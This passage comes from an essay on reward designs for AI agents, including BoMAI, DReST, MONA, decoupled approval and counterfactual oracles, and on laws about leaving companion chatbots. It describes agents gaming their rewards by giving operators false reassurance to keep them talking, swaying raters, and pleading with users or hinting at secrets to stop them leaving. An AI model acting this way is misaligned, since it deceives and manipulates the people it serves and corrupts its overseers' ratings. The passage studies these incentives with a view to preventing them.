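DReST would be hard to use in practice with a human operator. The experiments repeated each situation 32 times, and a person who has already heard the diagnosis can't ask about it afresh 31 more times, so training would have to use simulated operators. BoMAI also remembers everything that has happened to it, which would let it alternate between lengths on purpose.

### Laws about leaving a chatbot

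Governments can regulate what a chatbot does when a user wants to leave more easily than they can choose the company's reward function. China has had rules on humanlike AI services since July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 required services offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to exit, to let users leave without obstruction, and to stop promptly when a user asked to quit by button or keyword.

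American states have concentrated on reminders. New York's law on AI companions, as enacted in 2025, requires them to tell users at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, from the same year, requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the company knows to be minors. As enacted, neither law requires an easy exit or forbids a chatbot to argue when a user says goodbye.

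An exit button alone would do little about the retention incentive. BoMAI's operator has one from the start, but the agent still keeps them in the room by telling them they are well. A ban on obstructing departures could do more if regulators applied it to replies that plead with the user or hint at a secret, like those in the audit of companion apps. It would still not cover a false answer given before the user had thought of leaving. Regulators can check compliance with such rules by saying goodbye to the chatbot, without knowing how the company trained it.

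### The designs compared

The table assumes that each design works as intended. The entries for BoMAI's original rewards and for the single end reward also assume a sealed room.

| Design | Gain from keeping the operator | Gain from an early exit | Gain from swaying judgement | Stake in the outside world or the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step, 0 for missing steps | Large, and grows with the steps left | None | Yes | Only in the record, if the agent thinks it can change later |
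| Single end reward | Only if the rating would improve, and at most 1 | If the rating would fall | Yes | Only in the record, as above |
| Fixed session, neutral payoff | None if the credit is right | None if the credit is right | Yes | Depends on when people rate |
| Decoupled approval | None | None | Only by favouring the rated answer | None in changes that affect all ratings equally |
| Counterfactual oracle | None | None | None | In the outcome and its scoring, which a hidden answer shouldn't reach |
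| Prediction-scored answers | While teaching helps | If more talk would confuse | Only toward better predictions | In the outcome, but the agent can't represent changing it |
| MONA | None beyond the current rating | None beyond the current rating | Yes, for the current action | None beyond the current rating |
| DReST | None worth paying for | None worth paying for | Yes | Depends on the reward it adjusts |

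MONA and decoupled approval combine well. Both use a far-sighted rater and an agent that maximises only the next rating, so an overseer could rate separately sampled actions without changing anything else. Neither works with a single reward at the end of a long session, since the agent would have no rating to maximise before the last step. The designers could treat the whole session as one action, but the overseer would have to judge all of it at once. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately.

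DReST can be combined with a single end reward, because it only rescales the reward a session has earned. Adding a neutral departure payoff would bring little benefit, because that payoff is a manual attempt to make the agent indifferent to when the operator leaves, which DReST already aims to do.

An operator's opinion can't be part of a counterfactual oracle's reward, because the operator would have to read the answer first. But an operator could consult the oracle before rating another agent's work. A doubtful operator who has been giving that agent's false reassurance a 0.8 may stop doing so after seeing an estimated 30% risk of a stroke from the oracle, which has nothing to gain by alarming them.

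Cohen's prediction scores conflict with two of the other designs. In BoMAI, the operator has to enter every reward before the door opens, but a prediction can't be scored until afterwards. MONA forbids ratings based on outcomes. A designer who wants to use outcomes to correct the operator's mistakes therefore has to give up one of these protections and rely on the agent's inability to imagine changing the result.
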